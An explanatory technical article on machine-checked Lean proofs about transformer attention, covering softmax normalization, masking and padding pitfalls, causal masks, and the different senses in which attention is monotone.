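# Machine-checked proofs about transformer attention: normalization, monotonicity and Lipschitz continuity

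## What is attention, and what does it mean for a computer to check a proof about it?

A transformer is a neural network that represents a sequence, such as a text, as a list of vectors, one for each position. Attention mixes information between those positions. For each position, it computes a weighted average of vectors from across the sequence, with weights that depend on the sequence's content. Most large language models are transformers, so they run attention many times for each word they produce.

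Attention can be written in one line of algebra, which makes it well suited to exact theorems. Researchers have begun to write such theorems in proof assistants, which are programs that check every step of a proof. Three basic properties are well suited to this approach: normalization (the weights in the average sum to one), monotonicity (a higher score gives a higher weight) and Lipschitz continuity (the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input).

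### From vectors to attention weights

Write xᵢ for the vector at position i. Three matrices Wq, Wk and Wv, whose entries come from training, turn it into a query qᵢ = Wq xᵢ, a key kᵢ = Wk xᵢ and a value vᵢ = Wv xᵢ. Queries and keys serve only to compute scores. The score (or logit) of position j for position i is the dot product of i's query with j's key, divided by the square root of d, the number of coordinates in each:

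sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

The division keeps scores in a steady range. If the coordinates are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance one, the dot product has variance d, so longer vectors would produce larger scores. *Attention Scoring Functions*, a section of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, explains that dividing by √d brings the variance back to one.

Softmax then turns one query's scores into attention weights. It takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the total:

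aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + … + exp(sᵢₙ))

The output at position i is the weighted average aᵢ₁v₁ + … + aᵢₙvₙ. With the queries, keys and values as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, the whole computation takes its usual form, in which softmax acts on each row separately:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

If three keys have scores 0, 0.2 and 0.5, the exponentials of the scores are 1, 1.221 and 1.649, which add up to 3.870. Dividing each exponential by this total gives attention weights of about 0.258, 0.316 and 0.426. If the value vectors are (1, 2), (3, 4) and (2, −1), the output is about (2.057, 1.353). *Masked Attention Pooling Is Invariant to Padding and Permutation* (Sadek and Yilmaz, 2026) uses these scores and vectors for a simpler mechanism related to transformer attention. That mechanism pools a set of vectors into one and computes the scores with a shared scoring function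 instead of queries and keys, but the softmax and averaging are the same.

The word "weights" has two meanings in this field. Attention weights are numbers, such as 0.258, 0.316 and 0.426, that the network computes anew for each input. Trained weights, or parameters, are the entries of matrices such as Wq, which stay fixed after training.

A transformer layer runs several attention operations in parallel, called heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. *Attention (spec layer)*, part of the Lean neural network library TorchLean, defines an operation that projects the input into queries, keys and values, splits these into heads, applies the formula above in each head, and joins the results with a final matrix Wo. A mask excludes some positions from the average. The causal mask of a language model lets position i draw only on positions j ≤ i, so later words cannot influence earlier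 ones. A padding mask excludes the filler entries that software adds to make sequences the same length.

Residual connections and layer normalization also matter when layers are stacked. A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so that the block computes x + f(x) instead of f(x). Layer normalization takes one position's vector, subtracts the mean of its coordinates, divides by their standard deviation (with a small constant added to avoid division by zero), and applies a trained scale and shift. The first transformers, in 2017, normalized after the residual addition, while the "pre-norm" variant normalizes before the block. *Sightline* (2026), a work on how data flows through applications built on language models, contains a Lean model of a causal pre-norm layer. In this model, the attention heads take the normalized vectors at positions up to t as input and add their outputs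 to the running vector at t. A small feed-forward network then acts on each position separately, again with a residual connection.

### The three properties in plain terms

Normalization means one query's attention weights are never negative and sum to one. The output is therefore a weighted average of the values. In the example, the output's first coordinate, 2.057, must lie between 1 and 3, the smallest and largest first coordinates among the values.

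Monotonicity concerns how the attention weights change when one score changes and the others stay fixed. If the third score rises from 0.5 to 0.6, its weight rises from 0.426 to 0.451. The other two weights fall to 0.247 and 0.302 because each weight is divided by the same total, which has increased.

For Lipschitz continuity the question is how far an output can move when its input moves a little. A function f is L-Lipschitz if, for all inputs x and y,

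‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

where the bars denote a norm, a measure of the size of a vector. The Lipschitz constant of f is the smallest L for which this holds. The function f(x) = 3x has Lipschitz constant 3. The function f(x) = x² has none on the whole number line, because its slope grows without limit, but between −1 and 1 it has the constant 2. A constant that holds only near a given input, or within a stated region, is "local". The value also depends on the norms, so a Lipschitz constant means little until its author names them. And no experiment can establish one. The change of 0.1 in the third score above moved its attention weight by about 0.025, which is a fact about two inputs, whereas the definition covers every pair.

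### How Lean checks a proof

Proof assistants are designed for proving statements about every pair of inputs. Lean is both a proof assistant and a programming language, and a Lean file holds definitions, theorem statements and proofs in the same notation. The definition a theorem is about is called the specification, and it is separate from the code that runs on a graphics processor.

Normalization makes a convenient specimen. Yang (2026), in *Transformer Architectures as Complete Bayes Processes*, proves it on the way to a larger result about Bayesian inference, under the name softmax_sum_eq_one. In Lean's notation the definition and the statement can take this form:

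```lean
noncomputable def softmax {ι : Type} [Fintype ι] (s : ι → ℝ) (i : ι) : ℝ :=
  Real.exp (s i) / ∑ j, Real.exp (s j)

theorem softmax_sum_eq_one {ι : Type} [Fintype ι] [Nonempty ι] (s : ι → ℝ) :
    ∑ i, softmax s i = 1 := by
  sorry
```

In words, the theorem is that for every finite, nonempty collection ι of positions, and every assignment s of real-number scores to those positions, the softmax weights add up to one. The condition `Nonempty` is necessary because a sum over no positions is zero. The symbol ℝ stands for the exact real numbers, and `noncomputable` marks a definition that Lean will not compile into a runnable program.

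In Lean, `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof. It lets an author write the statement first and fill in the proof later. Lean issues a warning, but other proofs can still use the theorem.

*Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Freer and Subramanian (2026), explains that every proposition in Lean is a type and a proof is a term of that type. Completing a proof means replacing `sorry` with such a term. A proof of a "for every" statement is a function that takes any scores and returns a proof of the equation for those scores, so a few lines of text can cover infinitely many inputs. People seldom write these terms by hand. They use tactics, small programs that search for a proof and assemble the term. In one example from the notes, an encryption scheme combines a one-bit message with a one-bit key, and a single line of tactics proves that encrypting twice returns the message. The tactics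 split the claim into its four cases and evaluate each.

Real-valued scores can't be enumerated this way, so proofs about softmax start from general facts. Yang's proof needs two facts, that the exponential of a real number is positive and that a sum of positive terms over a nonempty set is positive. Both are in Mathlib, Lean's community library of formalized mathematics. By Freer and Subramanian's count, Mathlib contained 266,437 theorems and 127,144 definitions in March 2026. Without it, anyone proving something about attention would first have to construct the real numbers and the exponential function.

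The finished term goes to the proof kernel, a program of about 8,000 lines that checks whether the term has the type given by the theorem's statement. The tools that produce the term don't need to be reliable, because a buggy tactic or an AI system that guesses can at worst produce a term that the kernel rejects. In the talk *Lean*, De Moura (2026), the system's chief architect, adds that other programmers have written independent kernels in Rust and in Lean itself, and that a disagreement between two kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone.

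Acceptance by the proof kernel still leaves a gap that matters for anyone who reads a claim of formal verification. In the editor, a double check mark appears beside a proved theorem, and according to Lean's reference manual it appears even if the theorem relies on an earlier one whose proof is `sorry`. The remedy is the command `#print axioms`, which lists everything that a theorem and its dependencies assume without proof. An unfinished proof anywhere in the chain shows up there as `sorryAx`. A sound audit should list no axioms beyond these three:

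- `propext`: two propositions that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: if a construction treats two elements as equivalent, they become equal in the result. Mathlib builds the integers, the rationals and the real numbers this way.
- `Classical.choice`: from any type that is known to be nonempty, one may pick an element without specifying which.

Ordinary mathematics uses all three freely, so they are no cause for concern in a theorem about real-valued attention, but any other axiom is. An axiom with `_native` in its name means that the proof relies on the result of compiled code. This adds Lean's compiler to the trusted base, the unproved components that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. If a proof uses a custom axiom, the guarantee also depends on that axiom being true. Sadek and Yilmaz ran this audit on seven theorems and found the three standard axioms each time. *Sightline*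 reports the same for its 2,266 lines of Lean.

The Lean manual recommends a stricter tool called comparator for proofs from sources that might cheat, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. A trusted person first writes the theorem statements in a separate file. Comparator then builds the submitted proofs in isolation and checks that they prove exactly those statements using only permitted axioms. It can also check the result with several independent proof kernels. A person still has to judge whether the formal statements express what was intended.

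### Theorems about every network and certificates about one

The term "verified neural network" can refer to two kinds of result. An architecture-level theorem holds for every choice of trained weights and every input, while a weight-specific certificate is a proved statement about one trained network and a stated set of inputs.

The main results of Sadek and Yilmaz are architecture-level. One is that reordering the vectors, together with their scores, leaves the pooled output unchanged, for any number of vectors, any dimension and any function that scores each vector separately. Such theorems do not depend on the trained weights, so they still hold after retraining. They also hold for a network with random parameters, so they cannot imply that a model gives correct answers.

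George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) give a small example of the other kind in *TorchLean*, though it doesn't involve attention. They trained a linear classifier to recognize handwritten digits from 64 numbers per image. A separate program computed bounds on the classifier's outputs, and a checker written in Lean then replayed those bounds and tested whether the predicted digit could change if every input number moved by up to 0.02. The classifier was correct on 349 of 360 test images, and the checker certified 318 of the 360 as both correct and stable. No architecture-level theorem could establish this fact about the classifier's behaviour. However, the result covers only one matrix of numbers and small neighbourhoods of 318 images, and it no longer applies once the classifier is retrained. Turning a successful run into a proof also requires a general theorem that the property holds whenever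 the checker returns "true".

Normalization and monotonicity of softmax are properties of the architecture, since trained weights influence the scores but not what softmax does with them. Lipschitz continuity involves both the architecture and the trained weights. A theorem can give a bound for every network as a formula in the sizes of its matrices, but whether the bound is small enough to be useful depends on their trained values.

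### Earlier work in Isabelle and Coq

Proofs about neural networks in proof assistants predate the current work in Lean. George and colleagues cite Bagnall and Stewart, who used Coq in 2019 to verify bounds on how far a learned model's error on new data can exceed its error on the training data. In 2023 Brucker and Stell published tools for importing feedforward classifiers into Isabelle and proving safety or correctness properties of them. The same year, Aleksandrov and Völlinger used Coq to formalize piecewise affine activation functions, which are made of straight pieces. In 2025, with Gummersbach, they added a verified converter that brings networks into Coq. Much of this work suits feedforward networks made of linear maps and straight-line pieces. Softmax is neither linear nor made of straight pieces, because it contains an exponential and a division. Each of its outputs also depends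 on every score.

One project in Rocq, the new name for Coq, covers transformers. wal.sh's *Formal Verification of Transformer Architectures in Rocq* describes a model in which the shape of every array is part of its type, so a mismatch stops the program from compiling. A configuration must include a proof that the number of heads divides the vector length, so vectors of length 512 can be used with 8 heads but not with 7. The project defines about 20 operations that rearrange arrays, but for the roughly 30 numerical operations, including softmax, it declares only the shapes of their inputs and outputs. A function that returned only zeros would satisfy the same declaration as softmax, so the project cannot prove that attention weights sum to one, a theorem wal.sh lists as future work.

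## Do attention weights always sum to one, even with masking and padding?

In exact arithmetic, softmax weights sum to one whenever at least one key is included, and the proof takes three lines. With masking, an implementation can mistakenly leave an excluded key in the denominator, so the weights sum to one over the wrong set of keys. If the mask excludes every key, all the weights must be zero, so they can't sum to one.

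### The proof

For one query, let s₁, …, sₙ be its scores against n keys, and let Z = exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ) be the softmax denominator.

1. The exponential of any real number is positive, so every term of Z is positive.
2. If n is at least 1, Z is positive as well, and each weight aᵢ = exp(sᵢ)/Z is one positive number divided by another.
3. The weights share a denominator, so a₁ + … + aₙ = (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))/Z = Z/Z = 1.

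The argument uses only the fact that the exponential is positive. If 1 + s² replaced exp(s), the weights would still be positive and sum to one, but a very negative score would get a large weight. Normalization is therefore a weak property that many wrong formulas also have.

Every weight is also strictly positive. Plain softmax never excludes a key, however low its score, which is why exclusion needs a separate mechanism.

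Adding the same constant c to all of a query's scores leaves its attention weights unchanged. Since exp(sᵢ + c) = exp(c) · exp(sᵢ), the factor exp(c) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and it cancels. Scores of 1000, 1000.2 and 1000.5 therefore give the same weights as 0, 0.2 and 0.5. The weights depend only on the differences between scores, because the ratio of two weights is aᵢ/aⱼ = exp(sᵢ − sⱼ).

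Software relies on this property, called shift invariance. In single precision, the 32-bit number format common in machine learning, exp(s) overflows to infinity once s passes about 88.7. Implementations therefore subtract the largest score from every score before taking exponentials. The largest exponential is then exp(0) = 1, and the denominator lies between 1 and n.

The constant added to the scores must be the same for every key in a row, but it can differ between queries. For example, a trained bias that adds one fixed vector b to every key shifts all of query i's scores by (qᵢ · b)/√d, so it doesn't change the attention weights.

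TorchLean's softmax subtracts the row maximum, as practical implementations do. TorchLean's *Permutation Equivariance of Self-Attention (No Positional Encoding)* proves that, over the real numbers, this version equals the plain formula, so later proofs can ignore how the software chooses the value to subtract. These results apply to exact real numbers. In low-precision arithmetic, the computed weights can fail to sum to one.

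### Why there must be at least one key

Step 2 fails if n = 0, so Yang's theorem assumes nonemptiness. TorchLean's *Softmax analysis properties* builds the same condition into the input's type.

A tensor's type in TorchLean includes its shape. A vector of length n has shape `.dim n .scalar`, but the theorem requires a vector of shape `.dim (Nat.succ n) .scalar`, where `Nat.succ n` is n + 1. Since n is a natural number, this length is at least 1, so Lean's type checker rejects any attempt to apply the theorem to an empty vector.

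The proof keeps the subtracted maximum and shows that the denominator, a sum of exponentials, is positive. A second theorem extends the result to each row of a matrix. In attention, each row of the score matrix corresponds to a query and each column to a key, so each query's weights over the keys sum to one.

Most theorems about models are stated for an arbitrary number of keys nK rather than n + 1. A third theorem covers this case by taking any nK with a proof that nK ≠ 0 and converting one form into the other. The condition counts masked keys too, so a row can satisfy it even when the mask excludes every key.

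### Averages and dilution

Two useful bounds follow from positivity and the sum.

Because the output is a weighted average of the value vectors, it lies in their convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains them. For the values (1, 2), (3, 4) and (2, −1), the hull is a triangle, and the output (2.057, 1.353) from the earlier example lies inside it. No choice of scores can move the output outside the hull. The output is also never longer than the longest value vector, since ‖Σ aⱼvⱼ‖ ≤ Σ aⱼ‖vⱼ‖ ≤ max ‖vⱼ‖.

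Because the weights sum to one, a head cannot count identical items by averaging them. If every value vector is identical, the output equals that vector whether there are three keys or three thousand. A single head's output lies in the convex hull of the value vectors, but the output matrix Wo and the residual connection can each move the result outside it.

The second bound concerns long inputs. Suppose there are n keys and every score lies between −B and B. The numerator of any weight is at most exp(B). The denominator has n terms, each at least exp(−B), so it is at least n·exp(−B). Dividing gives

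aᵢ ≤ e^(2B)/n

With B = 1 and n = 1000, no weight can exceed 7.389/1000, or about 0.0074. This is close to the best possible bound, because if one key scores +1 and the other 999 score −1, the first key's weight is 1/(1 + 999·e⁻²), or about 0.0073. With few keys the bound is vacuous. For B = 1 and n = 5 it is 1.48, but no weight can exceed one.

Attention with bounded scores must spread out as the input grows. For one key among 1,000 to receive half the total weight when the others all score equally, its score must exceed theirs by ln 999, about 6.9. Among a million keys, the gap must be about 13.8. Each tenfold increase in the number of keys adds about 2.3 to the required gap. The largest gap a model can produce depends on its trained weights, which determine the lengths of its queries and keys.

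### Padding in the denominator

The filler rows that bring inputs to a common length should not affect the result. Sadek and Yilmaz study when this holds for attention pooling, the simpler mechanism from the earlier example. A typical use is in pathology, where an image of a tissue slide becomes thousands of tiles, each with its own vector, but only the whole slide has a label. Slides differ in their number of tiles, so batches need padding.

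Setting padded vectors to zero does not exclude them from the average, because a padded row with score 0 still adds exp(0) = 1 to the denominator. For example, two real items with values 2 and 6 and equal scores of 0 should average 4. Adding p padded rows with value 0 and score 0 leaves the numerator at 2 + 6 = 8 but raises the denominator to 2 + p, so the result is 8/(2 + p). With two padded rows it falls from 4 to 2, and with six it falls to 1. The amount of padding usually depends on the largest item in the batch, so the output for one patient's slide would depend on which other slides were in its batch.

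The attention weights in this faulty computation still sum to one, because there are 2 + p of them, each equal to 1/(2 + p). A normalization theorem about them would be true but would not reveal the bug.

Sadek and Yilmaz's definition avoids the mistake by removing masked rows from both places. For features xᵢ, scores sᵢ and a true-or-false mask:

- wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) if row i is valid, and 0 if it is masked
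- vᵢ = xᵢ if row i is valid, and 0 if it is masked
- Z = w₁ + … + wₙ
- D = Z if Z > 0, and D = 1 otherwise
- Pool(x, s, mask) = (w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ)/D

The rule for D handles the case in which every row is masked. The numerator is then zero, and dividing by 1 gives zero. The rule makes no difference in Lean, because Mathlib defines division by zero to give zero. On a real processor, however, 0/0 gives NaN ("not a number"), and almost everything computed from a NaN is also NaN. Including the rule in the definition lets the program follow the same steps as the mathematics.

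The paper tests this definition and four common alternatives in single precision in JAX, Google's Python library for numerical computing. The test input was the three vectors from the earlier example, for which the correct output is (2.0572, 1.3532). Two masked rows were then appended, filled first with zeros and then with NaN features. The last test had two rows, (1, 2) and (3, 4), both masked.

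| Method | Zero rows appended | NaN rows appended | Every row masked | Exactly unaffected by padding over the reals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set padded features to 0, leave scores alone | (1.3563, 0.8921) | (1.3563, 0.8921) | (0, 0) | no |
| Set masked scores to −∞ | correct | NaN | NaN | not applicable |
| Set masked scores to −10⁹ | correct | NaN | (2, 3) | no |
| Set masked scores to −∞ and masked features to 0 | correct | correct | NaN | not applicable |
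| Guarded definition | correct | correct | (0, 0) | yes |

Setting a score to −∞ ordinarily works because exp(−∞) = 0, but if the padded features are NaN, the output is still NaN because 0 × NaN is NaN. Using a large negative constant such as −10⁹ works in single precision because exp(−10⁹) is too small to represent and rounds to zero. Over the real numbers, the masked rows keep a tiny positive weight, so the theorem that padding has no effect is false. When all rows have a score of −10⁹, their weights are equal and the output is (2, 3), the average of two rows that should have had no influence.

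"Not applicable" appears twice because −∞ is not a real number, so those methods have no direct counterpart in a theorem over ℝ.

### The theorems about masked pooling

The central Lean file has only 79 lines, and its two main theorems rest on facts about finite sums.

The reindexing theorem shows that the pooled output stays the same when the features, scores and mask are all reindexed by the same one-to-one correspondence between two finite sets of row labels. The proof uses the fact that reordering the terms of a sum doesn't change the total, once for the denominator and once for each coordinate of the numerator.

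By the padding theorem, appending any finite set of masked rows leaves the output unchanged, whatever real features and scores those rows have. The proof splits each sum into a part over the old rows and a part over the new ones, and every term in the second part is zero. Together, the two theorems also cover padding scattered among the valid rows, because one can move it to the end, remove it and restore the order.

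Two smaller results show that changing the features or scores of masked rows does not affect the output, and that the output is the zero vector if every row is masked.

If at least one row is valid, the weights wᵢ/Z are nonnegative and sum to one. Sadek and Yilmaz state this as a remark but do not formalize it in the Lean development. A valid row contributes exp(sᵢ) > 0 to Z and no row contributes a negative amount, so Z > 0 and the weights sum to Z/Z = 1. TorchLean's row-sum theorems concern the unmasked softmax and assume only that the row has a key, whereas the masked version needs the row to have an *allowed* key.

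The definition accepts any scores, so it also describes one row of transformer attention, with the value vectors in place of the features and the query's scores in place of the scoring function's output. Both theorems therefore apply to that row.

Whole transformer layers need more care, because the order of the tokens affects more than the final sum. Sadek and Yilmaz exclude encoders that mix items before pooling, and note that these need their own proofs. TorchLean has one such proof, a Lean theorem that self-attention without positional information is permutation-equivariant, meaning that reordering the input tokens reorders the outputs in the same way. Pooling the outputs of such a layer with a reindexing-invariant average would give a result that doesn't depend on token order.

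### From the theorem to a JAX program

A theorem about a Lean definition does not by itself prove anything about Python code. Sadek and Yilmaz partly connect the two using jax-lean, Rush's library for bringing JAX programs into Lean.

When JAX runs a Python function it can first trace it, recording each elementary operation for inputs of a fixed shape. The record, a Jaxpr, is what JAX's compiler takes as input. The link from Jaxpr to theorem then has four steps:

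1. An importer writes the Jaxpr into Lean as a piece of syntax, and an evaluator gives every operation in it a meaning over the real numbers.
2. Separately, jax-lean generates a readable Lean function that should compute the same thing.
3. A translation certificate, which is a Lean theorem, establishes that evaluating the imported program agrees with the readable function on every real input of that shape.
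4. A further theorem, which the authors call a specification lemma, establishes that the readable function equals the general definition of masked pooling.

Readers don't have to trust the readable function, because Lean checks it against the imported program. A wrong masking rule would show up in the fourth step. If the program zeroed only the features, for example, the denominator would still include exp(sᵢ) for masked rows, and the equality with the definition would be unprovable.

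Two theorems were proved directly about the imported programs, which take inputs of shape [3, 2] and [5, 2], that is, three rows and five rows of two features each. The first is that permuting the input rows of the three-row program leaves its result unchanged. The second is that the five-row program, given three rows of data and two masked rows with any contents, returns the same result as the three-row program on the data alone. The second theorem relates two separately traced programs, and its proof has to treat the labels 1 to 5 as a set of three together with a set of two, which is why the reindexing theorem allows two different sets of labels.

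The general theorems hold for every size, but a Jaxpr has a fixed shape, so a collection of 10,000 tiles would need its own trace and certificate. A script generates both. It also regenerates the two existing Lean files and checks that they match the stored versions byte for byte.

The more serious limitation is that an engineer would not deploy the certified function. It takes exponentials of the raw scores without subtracting the maximum, so it overflows on large scores. The repository also contains a stabilized version that subtracts the maximum, but its search for the largest valid score starts from −∞. This version cannot be certified in jax-lean, which models only a part of JAX with finite real numbers. Shift invariance guarantees that the two versions agree for finite scores, but only by a pencil-and-paper argument about the formula. Certifying a stabilized version would require either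 computing the maximum without −∞ or using a semantics that includes infinite values.

The evidence for the stabilized function comes from tests. Six of them compare both versions with an independent formula in NumPy, another Python library. They use collections of 1, 3 and 17 items, random reorderings, up to 11 padded rows with NaN features and infinite scores, and scores near 1000. The comparisons allow a small tolerance because adding floating-point numbers in a different order can change the last digits.

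The proof still assumes that JAX's tracer and the importer are correct, although the importer ignores conversions between number formats. The proof does not cover the compiler that turns a Jaxpr into machine code. *JaxProof* (Song, 2025) works in the other direction, generating JAX code from networks written in Lean, and also treats floating-point numbers as real numbers.

### Rows with no key left

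Excluded keys should have zero weight, and the weights should sum to one. Both requirements can't hold if a mask excludes every key, because every weight would then be zero. Software must either drop one requirement or return no valid weights.

PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, has changed how it handles rows in which every position is masked. According to *Add a private _safe_softmax (#131060)*, a change to PyTorch's attention function, the developers had considered returning either a uniform average over all values or NaN. They chose NaN, partly because it was easier to implement and partly because users could cut the affected rows out of the output. But during training, the software computes gradients backwards through the same operations, and the gradients for a masked row were NaN even when the user had discarded that row.

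The change added a third option, where the output for a fully masked row is zero. This matches the guarded definition and Sadek and Yilmaz's theorem about all-masked inputs. PyTorch's weights therefore do not always sum to one, by design.

The implementation replaces any NaN that softmax produces with zero instead of checking whether the row is fully masked. The developers acknowledge that this would also silently zero a row whose scores already contained an infinity or a NaN, perhaps because of a fault elsewhere in the model, but they judged an exact check too slow. The convention may not hold on every path through the library. A later bug report, which TorchLean's *BugZoo* cites in its collection of common mistakes, describes NaNs from fully masked heads when the caller also asks for the attention weights.

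Some masks use a large negative constant. If −10⁶ replaces every score in a row of four, PyTorch's softmax gives each key a weight of 0.25. These weights sum to one, but they all go to keys that the mask was meant to exclude. Some programs add the constant to the existing scores instead. In exact arithmetic, this leaves the weights of a fully masked row unchanged, because softmax is shift-invariant.

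The mask constant varies between implementations. Modular's *mha_mask*, a module of attention masks in the programming language Mojo, sets it to −10,000. This is low enough when the other scores are of ordinary size, because single precision rounds exp(s) to zero when s is below about −104. Over the real numbers, however, one could not prove that masked weights are exactly zero, because exp(−10,000) is about 10⁻⁴³⁴³.

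TorchLean's specification uses the same idea as the guarded definition. It sets the numerator of a blocked key to exactly zero before dividing, which reproduces exp(−∞) = 0 without requiring infinities in the number system. If a row is fully masked, the denominator is zero, but the definition still returns a value because division in the specification always has one. According to the documentation, the caller is responsible for allowing at least one key per row. The attention function's type requires that keys exist, but not that the mask allow any of them.

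Fully masked rows occur in ordinary use. Software that generates text for several prompts at once often puts padding before the shorter prompts so that they all end in the same column. Under a causal mask, the first padding position can attend only to itself, and the padding mask excludes it, so its entire row is masked. Putting the padding at the end avoids this. Modular's combined mask allows a key only if it is no later than the query and within the sequence's valid length, so every query can attend to the first token as long as the sequence is not empty.

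### Causal masks

A language model learns to predict each token of a text from the tokens before it, and training handles all positions in one pass. At position 5, for example, the model learns to predict token 6. If it could use token 6 there, it could copy the answer. Raschka's *causal attention* explains that the model would then come to depend on information that is missing when it generates text, because the next token does not exist yet.

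A causal mask on its own never masks an entire row, because each position can attend to itself, so the weights in every row sum to one. The reference code for PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.scaled_dot_product_attention* builds this mask as a lower-triangular matrix of allowed pairs and adds −∞ to the score of every other pair.

Masking must ensure that the output at position i does not change when later tokens change, which is a stronger property than a statement about weights. For example, suppose position 2 of a three-token text has scores 0, 0.2 and 0.5, with the same values as before. Under a correct mask, the third key drops out, the weights are 0.450 and 0.550, and the output is (2.10, 3.10). If the software only set the third value vector to zero, the output would be (1.21, 1.78). If a different third token then raised the third score from 0.5 to 2, the output would fall to (0.49,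 0.72). The third value would still contribute nothing to the average, but the third score would increase the denominator, as padding did in the 8/(2 + p) example.

With exact masking the full property has a short proof. Take two texts that agree up to position i.

- The query at i and all keys and values up to i are the same in both texts.
- Later keys and values may differ, but their terms are zero in the numerator and in the denominator.
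- So the attention output at i is the same in both.

Layer normalization, the feed-forward network and the residual connection each act on one position at a time, so the vectors up to position i still agree after a whole layer. Repeating the argument layer by layer extends it to a model of any depth. The argument also covers adding tokens at the end, since they are masked from the earlier positions just as padding is.

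This also explains why software can generate text efficiently. Keys and values for earlier tokens never change as the text grows, so a program can store them in a cache instead of recomputing them. George and colleagues warn that a stale cache entry can let information from the wrong tokens into the current output.

Lean has checked the lemmas behind this argument. TorchLean's *Causal attention mask laws* proves that entry (i, j) of the causal mask is true exactly when j ≤ i, that the mask admits every past or current key, and that every later key receives a weight of exactly zero. The file describes these lemmas as the attention-level facts that a proof of non-interference needs. For state-space models such as Mamba, a different family of sequence models, TorchLean's *Causality of S4/Mamba-style recurrent blocks* proves non-interference itself, showing that appending future tokens cannot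 change outputs already produced.

Small coding mistakes can break causal masking without causing an error. TorchLean's bug collection includes a few lines of PyTorch that mark the future positions and then block every position except those, so each token attends only to later tokens. Every row but the last still sums to one and would pass a normalization check. The last token has no later tokens to attend to, so its row is fully masked and comes out as NaN. A theorem that later keys have zero weight rules out this mistake. The collection also cites a report that PyTorch's multi-head attention ignored a request for causal masking if the caller also asked for the attention weights. A proof about the mask would not rule out such a bug, because the code never applies the mask.

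The permutation theorem for self-attention no longer holds under causal masking, because the mask stays in place when the tokens move. The first token can attend only to itself, so its output is its own value vector. If the same token moves to second place, its output becomes a mixture of two value vectors. A causal transformer can therefore respond to word order even without explicit information about position.

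## In what sense is attention monotone?

Normalization fixes the sum of a query's attention weights, and the scores determine how that sum is divided among the keys. A common shorthand is that attention is monotone, meaning that a higher score gives more attention. This description fits at least four different claims, one of which is false.

| Name | Claim | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Of two keys, the one with the higher score has the higher weight. | Yes |
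| Response | Raising one score raises that key's weight and lowers every other weight. | Yes, with two or more keys |
| Monotone operator | For any two score vectors s and t, (softmax(s) − softmax(t)) · (s − t) ≥ 0. | Yes |
| Output | Raising a score never lowers any coordinate of the attention output. | No |

### Order

All the weights in a row share a denominator and the exponential is strictly increasing, so the weights have the same order as the scores. *What Is the Softmax Function?* (2021) mentions this shared order in passing, as a reason for using softmax to turn numbers into probabilities.

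A higher score guarantees a higher weight only within one row, and only among the keys that the mask allows. A query with scores 0 and 1 gives its second key a weight of 0.731, while a query with scores 5 and 5 gives each key 0.5. A blocked key with a score of 100 gets less weight than an allowed key with a score of −100.

### Response and the softmax Jacobian

The response claim is about the same key before and after a change, so a derivative is the natural tool. If p is the vector of one query's attention weights and Z is the softmax denominator, then pᵢ = exp(sᵢ)/Z.

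- The score sᵢ appears in both the numerator and the denominator of pᵢ. By the quotient rule, ∂pᵢ/∂sᵢ = (exp(sᵢ)Z − exp(sᵢ)²)/Z² = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).
- For any other key j, sᵢ appears only in the denominator, so ∂pⱼ/∂sᵢ = −exp(sⱼ)exp(sᵢ)/Z² = −pᵢpⱼ.

These derivatives make up the Jacobian of softmax:

J = diag(p) − ppᵀ

Here diag(p) is the matrix with the weights on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and ppᵀ has the entry pᵢpⱼ in row i and column j. For the running example, with scores 0, 0.2 and 0.5, the entries are:

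| | per unit of s₁ | per unit of s₂ | per unit of s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| change in p₁ | 0.192 | −0.082 | −0.110 |
| change in p₂ | −0.082 | 0.216 | −0.134 |
| change in p₃ | −0.110 | −0.134 | 0.245 |

With two or more keys, every weight lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the diagonal entries are positive and all the others are negative, whatever the scores. This proves the response claim. The Lipschitz constant depends on the norm of the matrix rather than the signs of its entries. With a single key, the weight is always 1, so raising its score has no effect.

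Each column sums to zero, because when one key gains weight, the others lose the same total amount. Each of the others loses in proportion to its own weight, so the ratios among their weights stay the same.

Algebra alone also gives the result for the key's own weight. Dividing the numerator and denominator of pᵢ by exp(sᵢ) gives

pᵢ = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(sⱼ − sᵢ)), where the sum runs over the other keys j.

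*On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (2025) uses this form to show that a softmax probability increases with its score's lead over each alternative. Even when several scores change at once, a key's weight rises if its lead over every other key grows. Otherwise, its weight can fall even when its own score rises. For example, if the second score rises from 0.2 to 0.3 while the third rises from 0.5 to 1.0, the second weight falls from 0.316 to 0.266.

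With two or more keys, the Lean statement `Monotone softmax` is false. Mathlib calls a function f `Monotone` if a ≤ b implies f(a) ≤ f(b), and for vectors a ≤ b means that the inequality holds in every coordinate. Softmax weights always sum to one, so two weight vectors can satisfy this inequality only if they are equal.

### The gradient of a convex function

Optimization theory uses a different definition, in which a map F from vectors to vectors is a monotone operator if (F(s) − F(t)) · (s − t) ≥ 0 for all s and t. The dot product multiplies the change in each output coordinate by the change in the matching input and sums the products, so one output can move in the opposite direction from its input if the other products outweigh it. In the example just given, the scores change by (0, 0.1, 0.5) and the weights by about (−0.061, −0.049, 0.110). The dot product is 0.050, which is positive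 even though the second key's weight fell as its score rose.

The usual proof goes through the log-sum-exp function, the logarithm of the softmax denominator:

lse(s) = log(exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

Its derivative with respect to sᵢ is exp(sᵢ)/Z, or pᵢ. Softmax is therefore the gradient of log-sum-exp, and J is its matrix of second derivatives. For any direction w,

wᵀJw = Σ pᵢwᵢ² − (Σ pᵢwᵢ)²

*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) points out that the right-hand side is the variance of wᵢ when one picks the index i with probability pᵢ. A variance is never negative, so log-sum-exp is convex. As the scores move in a straight line from t to s, with w = s − t, the dot product of the weights with w changes at the rate wᵀJw. This rate is never negative, so the dot product is at least as large at s as at t, which is the monotone-operator inequality.

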